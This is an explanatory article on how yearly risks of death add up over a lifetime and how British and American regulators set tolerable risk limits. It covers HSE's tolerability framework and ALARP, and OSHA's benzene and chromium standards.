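# Acceptable yearly risks of death in public policy, and how they add up over time

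## How a yearly risk of death adds up over a lifetime

Regulators who license reactors, chemical plants and similar hazards often set a ceiling on annual individual risk, the chance that a given person dies from a stated cause within one year. A common ceiling for the public is 1 in 10,000. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of industrial safety, defended that figure as the most that any member of the public should have to bear from a single large plant. HSE arrived at it by taking a tenth of the level it thought just tolerable for workers.

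A yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 is 0.01%, which few people would notice in any one year. Someone who runs it every year for 80 years has a chance of about 0.8%, or 1 in 125, of dying from it. If 60 million people ran it, roughly the population of England and Wales, about 6,000 would die every year. These are statistical deaths, meaning that the number is predictable but nobody can say beforehand who will die. *Death registration summary statistics, England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) reports 570,988 deaths from all causes for 2025, so 6,000 would be about one death in every 95.

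The upper limit on yearly risk matters for the few people nearest a hazard, and no regulator intends a whole country to live at that limit. HSE estimated that most people living around a modern nuclear station would face a risk of death close to 1 in a million a year. If 60 million people faced that risk, about 60 would die from it each year.

### The compounding formula

Write *p* for the yearly chance of death and *n* for the number of years. Someone alive at the start of a year survives it with probability 1 − *p*. To survive two years they must get through one and then the other, which has probability (1 − *p*)², and to survive *n* years (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The cumulative risk, the chance that this cause kills them at some point in the *n* years, is whatever is left over:

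cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.0001 and *n* at 80, the chance of survival is 0.99203 and the cumulative risk 0.797%.

Multiplying out the bracket gives *np* − *n*(*n* − 1)*p*²/2 plus further terms, but only the first term matters when *np* is small. People can therefore simply multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, so a risk of 0.01% a year over 80 years comes to 0.8%. This always gives a slightly high answer, because it counts people who have already died as if they were still at risk. The excess, as a proportion of the true answer, is roughly half of *np*, so a result of 10% is about a twentieth too big.

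When the yearly risk is large, multiplying it by the number of years gives too high a figure. HSE put the yearly chance of death at 1 in 100 for a person who spends five hours every weekend climbing rock faces solo. A climber who did this for 45 years would have a 36% chance of dying from it, but multiplication gives 45%. Over 100 years, the chance would be 63%, but multiplication gives 100%.

| Yearly risk | 1 year | 10 years | 45 years | 80 years |
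|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 7.7% (1 in 13) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.45% | 0.80% (1 in 125) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.010% | 0.045% | 0.080% (1 in 1,250) |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.0010% | 0.0045% | 0.0080% (1 in 12,500) |

The 45-year column stands for a working lifetime, the period over which American regulators usually add up risks at work.

The *n* in the formula can also count years of exposure added up across several hazards. A person exposed to ten plants, each imposing a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, accumulates 800 plant-years of exposure by the age of 80. Their cumulative risk is 7.7%, the same as from one hazard at 1 in 1,000 a year over the same period. A limit on the risk from each plant therefore does not by itself cap a person's total risk.

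### Constant rates, independent years and other causes of death

The formula is exact only if the yearly chance of death stays constant, the years are independent and nothing else can kill the person first. Real hazards rarely meet any of these conditions, but the error is modest when the risk is small.

If the yearly risk changes, the chance of surviving is the product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) and so on. For small risks, the cumulative risk is very nearly the sum of the yearly risks, regardless of their order. A risk that starts at 1 in 10,000 and shrinks by 5% every year adds up to about 0.2% over 80 years, and barely more if it continues forever. According to HSE, a worker's added risk of fatal cancer from radiation is essentially zero for the first 10 to 20 years of exposure and peaks 10 to 20 years after exposure ends. To compare this risk with accident risks, HSE had to average the total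 over the years of exposure, so the resulting yearly figure does not match the actual risk in any year.

Yearly risks are not independent when surviving one year is evidence about the risk in the next. Suppose half of a population faces a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year and the other half faces none. The average is 1 in 10,000, and over 80 years the hazard kills 0.794% of the population, against 0.797% if everybody shared the risk equally. If the rates are a hundred times larger, 2% and zero, it kills 40% over 80 years, against 55% with equal sharing, because many of the people at risk die early and the survivors come increasingly from the safe half. Uncertainty about the rate has the same effect. In the extreme case, where an accident would for some common reason happen every year or never, the chance of seeing it in 80 years is no greater than the chance of seeing it in one. Whatever the links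 between years, the cumulative risk cannot exceed the sum of the yearly risks as they stand at the outset, so multiplying by *n* still gives a safe upper bound.

A life table accounts for the other causes of death. It takes an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns and applies a real population's death rates to them, age by age. This is the compounding formula with a different *p* for each year of age. At the American death rates in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), 58,997 of the 100,000 reach the age of 80. The others die earlier and are no longer exposed to the plant's risk. The group lives an average of 73.4 years per person between birth and 80, so an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would kill about 0.73% of them by that age, compared with 0.80% if everyone otherwise lived to 80.

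### The yearly risk of dying from anything

The same tables provide figures to compare with a regulator's limit. The American figures below are for both sexes combined in 2024. The British figures come from ONS's *National Life Tables, United Kingdom* and cover 2021 to 2023.

| Age | United States | UK men | UK women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 280 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,200 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
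| 20 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 40 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 580 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 190 |
| 70 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 75 |
| 80 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 25 |

An added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year increases the yearly risk of death by very different proportions down this column. It doubles the risk for an American ten-year-old and nearly triples it for a British boy of the same age. It raises an American's risk by 14% at 20, by about 1% at 60 and by 0.2% at 80. Comparing a limit with "the ordinary risks of life" therefore makes it look much smaller for old people than for children, who also have the most years to lose.

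The background risk of death also changes over time. In 1992 HSE put a British man's chance of dying within the year at roughly 1 in 1,100 at age 20, 1 in 600 at 40 and 1 in 65 at 60. The risk has since fallen by nearly half at 20 and 60 but has barely changed at 40. A limit that has stayed at 1 in 10,000 is therefore a larger share of a 20-year-old man's total risk now than when HSE defended it.

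ONS's *National life tables* (2025) cautions that all such tables hold today's death rates fixed, so they do not estimate how long anyone now alive will live. A child of ten will be 80 in about seventy years, and nobody can yet measure the death rates that will apply then.

### Per year, per lifetime, per event

HSE defined a risk as the probability of a specified harm either within a specified period or as the result of a specified situation. A reader could easily confuse the two and be wrong by a factor of 80. For example, HSE gave the average chance that a woman dies as a result of having a child as about 1 in 10,000 (more exactly 1 in 13,000), which is about the same as its yearly limit for people living near a plant. A woman with two children runs the first risk twice, while someone who lives near the plant for 80 years runs the second 80 times.

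Lifetime figures can be misleading too, because they depend on how many years a lifetime covers. A lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 80,000 a year over 80 years, but 1 in 45,000 a year over a 45-year working lifetime. Neither yearly nor lifetime figures are much use for travel, so HSE compared air, road and rail by the kilometre or the journey.

In the 1970s Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision analysis, proposed a common unit of risk, the micromort. It is a one-in-a-million chance of death, about the same as the chance that twenty tossed coins all land heads. In *Plus*, an online mathematics magazine, David Spiegelhalter and Mike Pearson put a general anaesthetic at 10 micromorts, excluding the operation itself, and a day in an English hospital at 75 or more from safety lapses alone. They also noted that accidents, murders, suicides and other external causes killed 18,000 of the 54 million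 people in England and Wales in 2008, or about one micromort per person per day. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is 100 micromorts a year, which is about two a week and as much risk as ten general anaesthetics a year.

The micromort suits sudden death better than slow harm. Spiegelhalter and Pearson compare it to a ticket in a lottery with a million tickets, where the winning ticket means death. A person who survives a risky day throws the ticket away and starts afresh. A smoker keeps the tickets, and each cigarette adds more for every later draw. Radiation is more like smoking, while an explosion at a chemical plant is more like the ordinary lottery.

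### One person's risk and everybody's

All the figures so far describe individual risk, and they are meaningful only for a defined group. HSE pointed out that dividing hang-gliding deaths by the population of the whole country gives a tiny number that doesn't describe anyone's actual risk. For an industrial plant, the analyst instead imagines a person living at a particular distance from it, works out how often each kind of failure would happen and how much gas or radiation would reach that person, and adds up the results.

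Individual risk doesn't measure whether people die together. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in a small, separate accident, one dies each year on average, or about 80 over 80 years if newcomers replace the dead. If the only danger is instead an explosion that would kill them all, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same. But over 80 years, the most likely outcome by far is that nobody dies, and there is a 0.8% chance of an explosion that kills everyone.

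Societal risk is the chance of an accident that kills many people at once. HSE observed that people take deaths in one large accident more seriously than the same number of scattered deaths, partly because a large accident also brings disruption, fear and questions about who was responsible. Regulators who care about that difference need a separate limit on societal risk, because figures for individual risk can't show whether people would die together or separately.

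### One-off and continuing risks with the same total

A one-off risk, such as that of a surgical operation, is taken once, while a continuing risk recurs for as long as the exposure lasts. Even when their cumulative probabilities of death are the same, the expected years of life lost differ because the deaths occur at different ages.

Suppose everyone would otherwise live exactly 80 years. A newborn who takes a 0.8% risk of death all at once loses an average of 0.8% × 80, or 0.64 years (about 233 days). If the risk is instead spread over a lifetime at 1 in 10,000 a year, the deaths fall almost evenly across the 80 years. The average victim dies at about 40 and loses 40 years, so the average loss across everyone is 0.8% × 40, or 0.32 years (about 117 days).

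The fixed lifespan of 80 years is a simplification, but it changes the results only slightly. If we use the American death rates for 2024 instead, the continuing risk reduces life expectancy by about 0.33 years and the one-off risk at birth reduces it by about 0.63 years.

The gap arises from the age at which people face the risk. An 0.8% risk taken once at the age of 40 shortens life by an average of 0.32 years, exactly as much as the continuing risk does, while the same risk taken at 70 shortens it by about a month. HSE faced this problem when it compared radiation with accidents. A death from radiation typically took away about 15 years of life and an accidental death about 35, so HSE suggested that a radiation death might count as 15/35, or 0.43, of an accidental one. Discounting the later deaths at 3% a year, as an economist might, gave 0.55. HSE still counted all deaths equally in its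 main comparisons, but warned that this made radiation look worse than it was.

People can also reduce or end a continuing risk partway through. A patient under anaesthetic has already taken the whole risk, while the neighbour of a plant has taken only the risk of the years already past. If the plant closes after ten years, the neighbour's total risk is 0.1% instead of 0.8%. If engineers halve the yearly risk after twenty years, the total over the full 80 years is 0.5%. These reductions depend on somebody learning more about the hazard and acting on it, or on the neighbour being able to afford to move. They are also smaller when the harm develops slowly, since closing a source of radiation does not reduce the dose that people have already received.

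This possibility of later reduction is part of what HSE meant by a tolerable risk. People live with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it, will keep it under review and will reduce it further where practicable. HSE set the upper limit of tolerable risk at 1 in 10,000 a year. Someone would face that risk for 80 years only if nobody found a practicable way to reduce it in all that time. An acceptable risk, by contrast, is one that people are prepared to take more or less as it stands. HSE thought that about 1 in a million a year was low enough to be broadly acceptable, which adds up to 0.008% over 80 years.

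## Britain's limits for workers and neighbours of industrial plants

The word "tolerable" came into British safety regulation through a planning inquiry. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, reported in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the risks to individuals and to society that workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power stations. HSE recalled that many experts at the time thought such figures were too uncertain and too hard for ordinary people to understand, and that some thought publishing them would only provoke objections.

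HSE published a first version for comment in February 1988. Michael Barnes, a barrister, examined it closely at the inquiry into another station, Hinkley Point C, and HSE responded to him in the revised text of 1992. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) extended the scheme to all the risks from work that HSE regulates.

### Where the three figures came from

For workers, HSE started from the most dangerous established trades and judged that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Its examples were offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofers. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, ran a higher risk. HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made these risks hard to estimate. The few nuclear workers with the highest regular radiation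 doses faced roughly the same risk as the miners and roofers, while the average risk at power stations was 1 in 10,000 a year or lower.

The limit for workers is therefore based on the risk that people in dangerous jobs were putting up with in the 1980s. The fact that they stayed in those jobs is some evidence that they thought the risk worth taking, though weaker evidence in places with little other work. Because HSE set the limit at the level of the riskiest large trades, those trades were unlikely to exceed it.

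HSE set the public's limit at a tenth of the workers' because workers know about the risk and have some choice, whereas neighbours have no choice and include unusually vulnerable people. These are good reasons for a lower limit, but they don't explain why it should be ten times lower, and HSE gave no calculation. The legal limits on radiation dose at the time had the same ratio, at 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 5 for the public. HSE had already reached its public limit of 1 in 10,000 when it remarked that the figure "as it happens" matched the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident, so the comparison served as a check.

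HSE based its lowest figure, 1 in a million a year, on risks that people notice so little that they don't change their behaviour. Its main comparison was electrocution at home. It added the conditions that the activity brings some benefit and that proper precautions stay in place. In 2001 HSE also argued that electricity kills people every year, at a yearly risk of around 1 in a million per person, but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. This is a good reason to accept the risk from electricity, but a weaker reason to accept an equal risk from a hazard that saves nobody.

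According to HSE, Barnes proposed stricter limits, with an average risk to workers at a plant of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year and a risk to any member of the public of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE declined to make the workers' average a standard of tolerability because an operator could lower it by counting temporary staff or people who never go near radiation. HSE did think the average was a useful check for managers.

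HSE conceded more on the risk to the public. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the ceiling, arguing that Barnes had said what would make one particular station acceptable to him, not what the ceiling should be for every industrial plant in the country. But it adopted 1 in 100,000 as a "benchmark" for new nuclear stations because designers could broadly achieve it. HSE still expected that a handful of people near a new station might face a risk slightly above the benchmark. Older plants did not necessarily have to meet it, so the standard that protects a neighbour depends partly on the plant's age.

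### The workers' limit over a working life

The workers' limit adds up to a 4.4% chance of death, or about 1 in 23, over a 45-year working life.

HSE called a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 "just about tolerable" for a substantial category of workers to accept "for any large part of a working life", but didn't say how long that is. The total risk at the limit is 1.0% over ten years, 2.0% over twenty and 3.0% over thirty. One could read the phrase as a judgement that even 4.4% is tolerable, since that is the total over 45 years, which is certainly a large part of a working life. But the evidence behind the limit doesn't show whether workers had accepted a total that high. HSE compared the yearly death rates of whole trades, which are the same whether the same men stay for forty years or a new crew arrives every five. HSE would have needed to know how long miners or roofers stayed to work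 out the total risk they had accepted.

An employer could exploit a limit on each person's total risk by replacing workers before they reached it. If nine people each spend five years in a job at the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, each has a total risk of only 0.5%, but the expected number of deaths over the 45 years is much the same as if one person had held the job throughout. HSE assesses risk for a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, so an employer cannot avoid precautions by periodically replacing the people exposed. It also expects most precautions to apply however short the exposure, so a machine needs its guard even if someone uses it for only a few minutes.

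Few workers face a risk anywhere near the limit. The table shows the death rates HSE gave for 1999/2000, added up over 45 years.

| Group | Yearly risk of death | Total over 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 4.4% |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) | 1 in 12,984 | 0.35% |
| Mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas | 1 in 14,564 | 0.31% |
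| Construction | 1 in 21,438 | 0.21% |
| Services | 1 in 388,565 | 0.01% |

These figures are averages for whole industries, whereas HSE based its limit on the most exposed groups within them, so the gap looks somewhat wider than it is. Deaths from disease also complicate the comparison. HSE warned in 1992 that cancers are hard to trace to a person's work, and that asbestos had killed many thousands of people years after they handled it. Still, HSE conceded in 2001 that its limits "rarely bite". It said the limits were based on the activities that are hardest to control and reflected international agreements, and that most British industries did much better.

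### What the law requires below the limit

Meeting the limit does not by itself satisfy a plant's legal duty. HSE divides risks into three bands. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases such as rescue work by the emergency services. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In 1992 HSE stated that employers must do better than the just tolerable level.

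HSE described the scheme as a mixture of three ways of regulating. The first, a fixed ceiling on risk, gives each person a minimum level of safety but ignores what further precautions would cost or save. The second, weighing costs against benefits, takes these into account, but on its own would allow any risk, however high, if reducing it cost enough. The third, requiring the best available technology, ignores cost altogether and would require a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicines plant. HSE's scheme applies the ceiling to the top band and weighs costs against benefits in most of the rest. It requires at least established good practice everywhere, whatever the calculated risk.

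The test of what is "reasonably practicable" goes back to a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, not merely greater than the benefit.

To compare the cost of a safety measure with the risk it removes, HSE uses the value of preventing a fatality. Economists estimate this value from what people pay, or say they would pay, for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay an average of £10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £1 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. In 2001 HSE used a value of about £1 million, and twice that for deaths from cancer, but stressed that this was not the price of anyone's life.

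The figure came from the transport ministry, which first proposed £500,000, in 1987 prices, for judging road schemes. According to HSE, the ministry chose a figure at the very bottom of the range in the research because it did not want to depart too far from its earlier values. HSE therefore treated the updated 1992 figure of £660,000 as a minimum. By 2008 the usual figure was about £1.65 million. HSE used it in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it wrote for sites with major-accident hazards and has since withdrawn.

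It is less settled how much more than the benefit an operator must spend. The withdrawn guidance assumed a multiplier of at least 1, rising as the risk nears the limit, and mentioned 10 as a possible maximum. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's separate nuclear regulator since 2014, has no formula either. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) still uses a factor of 10 as the starting point for high risks, based on evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry.

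The size of the multiplier can make a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 people live close to a chemical works, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there, which is half the limit for the public. A second shut-off system would halve that risk for the remaining 30 years of the works' life.

- **Deaths prevented:** 200 people × 1 in 40,000 × 30 years, or 0.15 on average.
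- **Value of the benefit:** £150,000, at £1 million for each death prevented.
- **Most the operator might have to spend:** between £150,000 and £1.5 million, with a multiplier between 1 and 10.

The operator must install the system if it costs £100,000 but can refuse if it costs £2 million, which leaves the neighbours with a risk that adds up to 0.15% over the 30 years. At £600,000, the operator's duty depends on whether the right multiplier is above or below 4, which neither the courts nor the regulators have settled.

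The example leaves out discounting, which gives later benefits less weight. In 2001 HSE discounted at 6% a year but raised the value of safety by 4% a year as incomes grew. Applying both rates would reduce the £150,000 by about a quarter.

Unlike the yearly limit, ALARP takes into account how many years a plant will run. If the works were due to close in three years, the same system would be worth only £15,000 before the multiplier, and the operator could more easily refuse it. The duty is therefore strictest for plants with many years left to run, where the risk has the most time to add up. But it only compares the cost of a precaution with the deaths it would prevent, and sets no maximum for anyone's total risk.

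### Accidents that kill many people

For accidents with many deaths, HSE looked for large risks that the country had already chosen to tolerate. One was at Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where oil and chemical installations stood near a large population. After safety improvements, the estimated chance of an accident there with more than 1,500 casualties was 1 in 5,000 a year. Another was at the Thames Barrier, whose specification allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a tide would overtop it. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was about the highest chance of a major disaster that the country would tolerate where it had little choice. It thought people might reasonably ask for a lower risk from nuclear power, since they could choose to do without it.

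Under HSE's more specific limit of 2001, a risk is intolerable if a single industrial site has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 people or more. HSE again relied on Canvey Island, where ministers had judged the remaining risk just tolerable after debate in Parliament. An earlier committee on the transport of dangerous goods had also started from Canvey and from 1 in 5,000 a year, but for an accident with 500 deaths. The same precedent has supported two limits that differ tenfold in the number of deaths, which suggests that neither is very exact.

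Regulators extend the limit to other accidents by drawing a line on a graph of frequency against number of deaths (an F-N curve). In the withdrawn guidance for major-accident sites, an accident with ten times the deaths had to be ten times rarer, so a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths corresponded to 1 in 50,000 for 500 deaths. But HSE's policy in that guidance was not to enforce risk reductions where the only problem was the number of people who might die together. It asked operators to take cheap measures voluntarily and hoped for larger improvements when they replaced old plant.

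HSE advises planning authorities against most new housing where the yearly risk is above 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit it tolerates for people who already live beside a plant, because refusing permission for a house costs much less than making an existing plant safer. Supermarkets need separate treatment because each shopper is there so briefly that the individual risk is tiny, but an accident on a busy afternoon would be a disaster. By 1992, HSE had assessed more than 5,000 proposed developments over 15 years. Each would have added very little to the national risk, but HSE acknowledged that, without control, together they would eventually have added a good deal.

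### A whole programme of reactors

Limits on individual risk also allow any number of reactors, because somebody who lives near one station is hardly affected by another a hundred miles away. But each additional reactor raises the chance of a serious accident somewhere in the country.

HSE considered a reactor accident that would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, most of them years later from cancer. It estimated that a programme of 20 to 50 modern reactors had about the same chance of killing hundreds of people as the installations on Canvey Island. If that chance was 1 in 5,000 a year, the yearly chance for each reactor would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000, and the whole programme would have a 0.8% chance of such an accident over 40 years of operation.

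These estimates were rough. In 1988 HSE thought a programme of 20 reactors was perhaps ten times less likely than Canvey to cause an accident of that size, but it took little account of human error in its calculation. By 1992 it believed that human error and other factors that are hard to quantify could make a large release of radioactivity up to ten times more likely.

In 1992 HSE also stopped setting a limit for a whole programme of reactors. In 1988 it had proposed that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from all the reactors together, would be just tolerable. Its later estimate put the programme at roughly twice that limit, if HSE meant accidents of about the same size in both cases. HSE still thought there was clearly a maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate, but found it difficult or impossible to say what that number was. Nobody knew how safe future designs would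 be, competing companies would propose stations one at a time, and an accident at a French reactor could affect southern England whatever Britain decided. HSE chose instead to limit the risk of a major accident at each plant, and to make a broad judgement about the total risk whenever somebody proposed a new plant.

A limit on the risk from each plant limits the total risk only if somebody also controls the number of plants. If every reactor is at the cap of a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, 20 reactors have a 0.8% chance of at least one in 40 years, and 50 have a 2% chance. Each approval adds little to the total. The later decision-makers to whom HSE left the judgement therefore have to consider the reactors likely to follow as well as the one under discussion, and HSE gave them no figure to judge against.

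### The limits in use

Companies have to translate HSE's figures into targets for their own plants, and some do it badly. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) describe mistakes they have seen in a common type of study that counts the safeguards between a fault and an accident. Some analysts compare the risk to a group with a limit meant for one person. Others think each person's limit should be ten times lower if ten people are exposed. Some also compare the risk from a single accident scenario with a limit for all the dangers on a site, so ten scenarios could each use up the whole limit. The consultants recommend making the target for one scenario ten times stricter, though they say ten is only a rule of thumb.

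The people most at risk can be hard to identify. Suppose an explosion would kill six operators and four maintenance technicians. If 30 operators share the shifts and the site has only eight technicians, each technician is two and a half times as likely as each operator to be among the dead, even though more operators would die.

Stanley and colleagues report that similar sites with similar hazards sometimes use targets that differ by orders of magnitude, so one site may lack protection while another pays for equipment it doesn't need. They base this on their experience as consultants and don't count how often it happens. Part of the confusion may come from HSE's wording. Stanley and colleagues define individual risk as a person's risk from all hazards, at work and at home, whereas in 1992 HSE set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000 from any single large plant.

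Many in the nuclear industry told the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) that the prevailing reading of "reasonably practicable" encouraged risk aversion and raised costs. In the taskforce's final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the economist John Fingleton (2025) blamed a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success. He concluded that the government should define the national standard for tolerable risk, instead of leaving it to individual regulators. ONR (2025) welcomed the findings. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025), the lawyer Lloyd Nail expected consequences well beyond nuclear power, because the test of gross disproportion applies to health and safety law generally.

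The UK government replied in March 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation*. It kept HSE's framework but promised that an expert panel would report by June. The panel was to define the framework's terms for the nuclear industry and clarify what operators must do about risks that are broadly acceptable. HSE had been inconsistent about such risks. In 1992 it said that regulators need not ask for further improvement when the risk was below 1 in a million a year, but in 2001 it said that employers must still take any reasonably practicable measure. The government also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and expected regulators to publish revised guidance in December 2026.

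Its main example of excessive caution was ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's dose from a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. At the rate HSE used in 1992, of 5 fatal cancers for every 100,000 people who receive one millisievert, a dose of 0.02 millisieverts carries a risk of 1 in a million. The UK government objected that the target leads regulators to demand expensive upgrades with no health benefit, but it also kept the standard assumption that any dose carries a proportionate risk. On that assumption, the upgrades have a very small health benefit, so any objection to them has to be about their cost.

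## Lifetime cancer limits in American regulation

Britain's limits apply to each year separately, but American regulators who limit exposure to cancer-causing chemicals usually start from the risk over a lifetime or working life, because a carcinogen seldom kills anyone in the year of exposure. Leukaemia caused by benzene, for example, can take from two to more than twenty years to appear.

In the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, Congress told the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic substances, as far as feasible, so that nobody suffers "material impairment" of health even after regular exposure throughout a working life. Senator Peter Dominick, who negotiated the wording, explained that a substance might do no harm over a short time but be very dangerous to someone who worked with it for the rest of their career. Congress did not say how large a risk had to be before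 the government could act. Justice John Paul Stevens gave the Supreme Court's best-known answer in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980).

### The benzene decision

Refineries, chemical plants and tyre makers handled large amounts of benzene, a liquid that evaporates easily, and petrol contained up to 2% of it. From 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace standards on behalf of the Secretary of Labor, limited benzene in the air to 10 parts per million, averaged over an eight-hour day. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 part per million without estimating how many cancers this would prevent. Its policy was to presume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless proven otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could meet and stay in business.

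OSHA had good evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at high exposures, but little evidence about exposures of 10 parts per million or less. Government researchers had found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among workers at two Ohio plants, but OSHA conceded that the study didn't show harm below 25 parts per million. Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would be expected, and the three who died had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 parts per million. However, all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures. Employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment and up to $205 million on first-year running costs to reduce the exposure of some 35,000 workers.

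The oil industry challenged the new limit, and the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four. Stevens wrote for a plurality, short of a majority of the Court. He reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, since few people call driving or breathing city air unsafe. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a "significant risk" to health. Justice William Rehnquist provided the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to make a choice that belonged to Congress.

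Stevens illustrated the test with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant. A reasonable person might well consider the risk significant, however, if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. Stevens left OSHA to decide where in this millionfold range a risk becomes significant. He accepted that this was largely a question of policy and allowed OSHA to err towards protecting workers too much where the science was uncertain.

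His examples also cover different periods, since one is about a single drink and the other about regular exposure. In *Human and Ecological Risk Assessment*, Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson (2023) calculated that eight such drinks a day for 70 years would add up to a risk of about 2 in 10,000, which is only five times smaller than 1 in 1,000. They thought it more likely that the Court had a lifetime risk in mind both times and described the first one badly.

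OSHA might have passed the test with its opponents' figures. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would kill at most two people every six years among about 30,000 workers. Each worker's risk would then be 1 in 90,000 a year, or 1 in 2,000 over 45 years, which is half the risk in Stevens's second example. But most of these workers were exposed to far less benzene than the old limit of 10 parts per million allowed. Of 496 exposed petrochemical workers in one survey, only seven breathed more than 5 parts per million. A worker who spent a whole career at the old limit would therefore have run a much higher risk than average, quite possibly above 1 in 1,000. OSHA, however, had rejected the witness's method and offered no estimate of its own.

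Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, argued that Stevens had invented the test. Congress had told OSHA to protect workers as far as feasible, without requiring it to prove first that a risk was significant. Marshall also doubted that anyone could produce the numbers. Few workplaces had kept benzene near 10 parts per million for long enough for leukaemia to show up, and nobody had measured earlier exposures properly. Under Stevens's test, he argued, OSHA would have to either wait for better data, leaving workers exposed to an uncertain risk, or present speculative assumptions to the public as if they were knowledge. Stevens replied that OSHA had not seriously tried to estimate the risk, because it believed that only absolute safety was acceptable.

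Marshall was confident the decision would not last, but OSHA was still applying the test decades later. In 1987 it reintroduced the 1 part per million limit, this time with an estimate of the risk.

### OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000

OSHA took its figure of 1 in 1,000 from Stevens's second example, and the period it applies to, a working life, from the Act. In a rule on chromium, OSHA (2006) explained that it had always assumed a working life of 45 years, from age 20 to 65, when deciding whether a risk was significant.

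Stevens used 1 in 1,000 as an example of a risk that OSHA could act on. He did not forbid employers to exceed it or call smaller risks insignificant. People sometimes describe the benchmark as a ceiling, however. The industrial hygienist Andrey Korchevskiy writes in *The Safety Threshold* that the Court held that a lifetime risk of fatal disease above 1 in 1,000 should not be tolerated. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, uses a stricter figure of 1 in 10,000 over 45 years, but it can only make recommendations.

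OSHA's benchmark is low compared with the average risk of a fatal accident at work. According to the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*, written in the early 2000s, the average American in a private firm with at least 11 employees had a 2.9 in 1,000 chance of dying in such an accident over 45 years, at 1984 rates. The risk ranged from 7.6 to 18.6 in 1,000 in dangerous industries such as mining, and from 0.9 to 1.8 in 1,000 in the safest, such as services. A worker exposed to one chemical at OSHA's benchmark level of risk therefore faces about as much extra risk as a service worker faced from accidents.

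### What remained after the chromium rule

The 2006 rule covered hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer when inhaled. OSHA cut the limit from 52 to 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The table shows OSHA's estimates of the extra lung cancers among 1,000 workers.

| Chromium in the air (micrograms per cubic metre) | Years of exposure | Extra lung cancers per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 52 (old limit) | 45 | 101 to 351 |
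| 52 | 20 | about 50 to 200 |
| 52 | 5 | 11 to 55 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 to 12 |
| 5 (new limit) | 45 | 10 to 45 |
| 0.25 | 45 | 0.53 to 2.3 |

OSHA estimated that the new limit would reduce the risk by a factor of eight to ten. But the remaining risk was 10 to 45 times its benchmark of 1 in 1,000, and OSHA called it "still clearly significant". Because the risk is roughly proportional to the length of exposure, somebody working at the new limit would reach 1 in 1,000 after one to four and a half years.

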